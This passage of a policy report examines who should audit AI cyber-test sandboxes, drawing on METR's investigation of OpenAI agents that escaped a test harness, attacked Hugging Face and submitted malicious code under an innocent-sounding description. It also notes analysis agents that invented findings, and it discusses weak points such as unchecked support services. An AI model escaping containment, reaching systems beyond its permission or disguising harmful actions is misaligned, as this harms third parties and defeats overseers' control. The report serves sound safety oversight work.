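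OpenAI and METR agreed on the terms on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI disclosed its role. Two METR employees and Greenblatt of Redwood planned to spend two days on site. They raised questions about the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

At first, METR worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For METR's last visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. METR then expanded and revised its report. A search for known signs of an attack can miss agents that did something unexpected, so an auditor should have a say in how the developer selects the records it provides.

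The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could request more data. They could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the research model that had done most of the damage because OpenAI had deactivated it. Those limits would be more serious in an audit done before the run, because an auditor who sees only what the company provides is unlikely to find a route out of the sandbox that the company has forgotten.

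OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. The parties agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what they did and why. OpenAI asked for one of these, which was whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and OpenAI's planned repairs. Because METR's report left out the safeguards and repairs, which a pre-run audit would have to cover, it is not evidence that OpenAI's rebuilt environment is secure.

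METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Because METR could use the credits only for the investigation, they created less of a conflict of interest than a payment of that size would have. But they also made METR dependent on OpenAI, which controlled how quickly METR could use them. OpenAI raised that limit tenfold between the first and last visits, which METR found very helpful.

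METR needed that capacity for the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-sounding description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR says that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that six days was far too short for people to do the work themselves.

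A pre-run audit would need less AI help, because the auditor can examine the environment before models have filled it with millions of messages and files. If it still needs some, using another developer's model would at least avoid having a model review copies of itself.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to publishing 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to OpenAI had more than 100. METR could tell readers whether the missing material mattered, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what the report noted. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

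METR disclosed another source of pressure, its worry that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. It says this influenced its judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. The report did contain unwelcome findings for OpenAI, including altered transcripts. But an auditor with harsh findings could face the same pressure before a test, particularly if those findings would delay a release and the developer could choose someone else next time.

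The nearest precedent for a pre-run audit is from March 2026. According to METR (2026), one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise covered Anthropic's internal use of agents, not a cyber test, but a developer could arrange a similar one for a harness.

### How independent is METR?

METR depends on donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses significant amounts of their free computing credits. It refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies and has a conflict-of-interest policy.

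SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges suggests that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic.

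The criticism about authority matters most for a harness audit. Social ties might make an auditor more sympathetic to the developer, but anyone who repeats the check would still find an open internet connection. The decision to delay a test is harder to verify and easier to influence. If the developer can ignore the auditor or end the arrangement, a correct finding may have no effect.

METR's agreements with Anthropic have become less restrictive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's account of its own risks. Anthropic could veto publication, but it did not do so or redact anything. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that, under the newer arrangement, six METR evaluators have access similar to an employee's and can publish without Anthropic's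 approval.

But Anthropic can still redact what auditors publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic did this to keep information from rival developers, and METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. Readers may therefore have to trust an auditor's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence, even when the company has no veto. That assessment concerned how much AI speeds up AI research, though, so it isn't evidence of how Anthropic would treat a harness audit.

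METR has also agreed to review Anthropic's four incidents in Irregular's tests and the one at AISI. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published either review. The agreement that Anthropic announced on 9 September was for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend, and allowed Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. If the eight weeks began around that date, they ended in early November.

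The Anthropic review was useful even before METR reached any conclusions, because Anthropic discovered the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR. An audit can make a company check its records more carefully, since someone else is about to read them.

The AISI review involves a different conflict of interest, because AISI is one of METR's funders and partners. METR says it avoids this kind of financial relationship with AI companies. The funding doesn't mean METR will be lenient, but AISI could make the review more convincing by having a second evaluator that it doesn't fund repeat part of the work.

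### Arguments for and against outside auditors

An outsider is less likely to share the builder's assumptions. In Irregular's tests, someone who had seen neither company's plans would have had no reason to assume that either company had closed the network. An outsider who works with several developers may also recognise a fault that each of them sees only once. METR has some of that experience, having assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

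In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that wider access makes external tests more rigorous and gives governments and the public more reason to trust the results. They also describe the main objections. Outsiders could leak or misuse sensitive information, and an evaluator with several clients could carry one company's secrets to another. Supervising outsiders also takes up the developer's time.

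The secrecy objection is weaker for a harness audit than for the tests that Charnock and colleagues mainly discuss. The fullest access they describe lets evaluators examine a model's internals and retrain it. Someone checking whether a sandbox is sealed needs the network plan, credentials and supporting services, but not the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). That information is still useful to an attacker, but the developer can reduce the risk with temporary accounts and records of what the auditor opened, which Charnock and colleagues say other industries already use.

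Auditors can also limit who knows what within their own organisations. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. But attackers have targeted METR's own systems. In May, an attacker tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. An auditor that collects descriptions of several developers' weaknesses therefore needs good security.

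An outsider can do most of the audit while the developer is still training the new model. This includes tracing the paths out of the sandbox, testing the network and trying the shutdown. Only the model's own escape attempts and a last check for changes have to wait until the model is ready. Starting early matters because outside testers often get little time. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and adding a full audit to that week would have left even less time for testing.

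The shortage of experts may be harder to overcome. METR lists 27 technical staff and has six evaluators at Anthropic alone. Few people understand network security and model behaviour equally well, and developers and AISI both want to hire them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators despite many questions about the field's independence and the state of its science. A network specialist can work with someone who studies models, and both can be reserved for auditing the tests that could do the most harm.

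The strongest reason for caution about outside auditors is that two outside organisations, Irregular and AISI, had incidents while running tests themselves. Neither was auditing someone else's tests at the time, so the incidents are a reason to audit every organisation that runs such tests, including any that might later act as auditors. That includes METR. On 31 August, METR said an initial scan had found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during its own evaluations, and promised a more detailed update. METR did that scan itself, so another organisation would still need to check it.

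### Who could require an audit?

The developer that supplies the model has the most direct power, because it can refuse to supply the model. Anthropic's practices for its testing partners already rely on this power. OpenAI said on 4 August that it would review its terms for outside testers, including those on isolation, credentials, monitoring and when to stop. It also promised clearer rules for reporting incidents. AISI had detected its incident on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August.

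Contracts like these apply to the harness itself, and a developer could make an outside audit a condition. But they don't cover tests the developer runs itself, such as the one OpenAI's models escaped from.

The White House's voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence could affect those tests. Its signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

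The companies will therefore have to choose auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply. The Accord will probably cover evaluation environments only if the standards count a test harness as an internal control. The standards could require an auditor to check the network before each high-risk test, or only to confirm that the company has a safety policy. Irregular and AISI are not among the six, so the standards would also have to cover tests that a company's partners run on its models.

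Anthropic might choose an auditor using its own criteria for evaluators. It wants them to have expertise in testing advanced models, to hold no shares in the company, and not to depend on it financially or operationally. It already works with METR, the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Hugging Face has a strong reason to care about containment because OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, but it also has business interests in the AI industry.

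A separate US order, Executive Order 14409, sets up a voluntary, classified assessment of models' cyber abilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Developers that take part may have to give the government a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standards and decides which models meet them. The assessment will need a secure place to run the models.

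The federation's article proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on AI developers for money. They could audit classified test environments that few others are allowed to see. But under the proposal, the Department of Defense, which includes the National Security Agency, would appoint them, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

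The EU's Code of Practice asks developers that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't explain what this means in practice. An evaluator with good access could ask about the harness, but being allowed to test the model doesn't entitle them to inspect the developer's own test environment.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI directly concerns an evaluation environment. The state sued on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, which it alleges was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The suit does not require other companies to audit, but if California wins, developers will have a financial reason to find faults in their evaluation environments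 before they cause harm, and to keep evidence that they looked. A settlement could also require OpenAI to accept outside audits.

Congress could create a general duty, but none of its three major proposals had become law by 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer, reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

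Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Approval at that stage would come too late to prevent an accident in a pre-release test, and the requirement wouldn't apply to a model the company never meant to release, such as OpenAI's research model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards, so a power to block models would not by itself require anyone to secure a sandbox.

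The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a test being prepared if their powers extended that far. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. An attack on an outside company during a test seems to count as such an action, so developers would have a strong reason to check the harness even if the law never mentioned harnesses. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

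All three bills would also lead to more evaluations. If those include cyber tests with reduced safeguards, more test environments would need an audit. Congress could require anyone who runs such a test, including the new regulator, to have another organisation check the harness first.

### Dividing the work

No candidate is good at everything, so it is best to divide the work. The builder can do the routine checks, such as solving the tasks and confirming that the network is closed. A separate team can try to break the harness. An outsider can verify the result, and a named person can refuse to let the test begin.

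The attacking team should not report to the head of the evaluation, because that person may need the results by a certain date. At a large developer, the security team could carry out the attack. A small evaluator may have to hire a firm or borrow staff from another organisation. The team also has to be free to attack supporting services that it hasn't been told about, since the package service was the weak point at OpenAI.

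The outside auditor has a smaller job, but it should repeat some of the checks on the real system rather than only read the other teams' reports. It should choose those checks itself, without telling the builders in advance. It should also be able to publish whether the harness passed, even if it has to keep the details of a flaw secret until the developer has fixed it. METR's right to disclose the existence of important redactions is a useful model.

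The person who can refuse the run needs to be senior enough to overrule the team that wants it, and should have to give written reasons for going ahead despite a warning. A named decision-maker might still have let OpenAI's run continue on 27 June, but it would have been clear who was responsible for asking what else the agents could reach and who had accepted the risk.

The three main cases needed different parts of this arrangement. Irregular's tests needed the builder to check the connection, or an outsider to notice that nobody had checked it. OpenAI needed a capable attacking team, and AISI needed someone who could refuse a run even though its network was working as planned.

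Using all four roles for every test would be slow and expensive. A test of a weak model with its normal safeguards may need only the builder's checks. Using all four makes sense for the first cyber test of a new model with reduced safeguards, for a new vendor, and for any harness that has just had an incident. For routine repeats, the builder can rerun the automated checks, and the outsider can make occasional unannounced visits.

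The developer could still appoint a weak outsider or overrule a strong one. To make that harder, it could agree that a high-risk test can't start without the outsider's approval, and that it will publish a notice if it ends the agreement early. This voluntary commitment would be easier to break than a law, but the public would at least know if the developer broke it.
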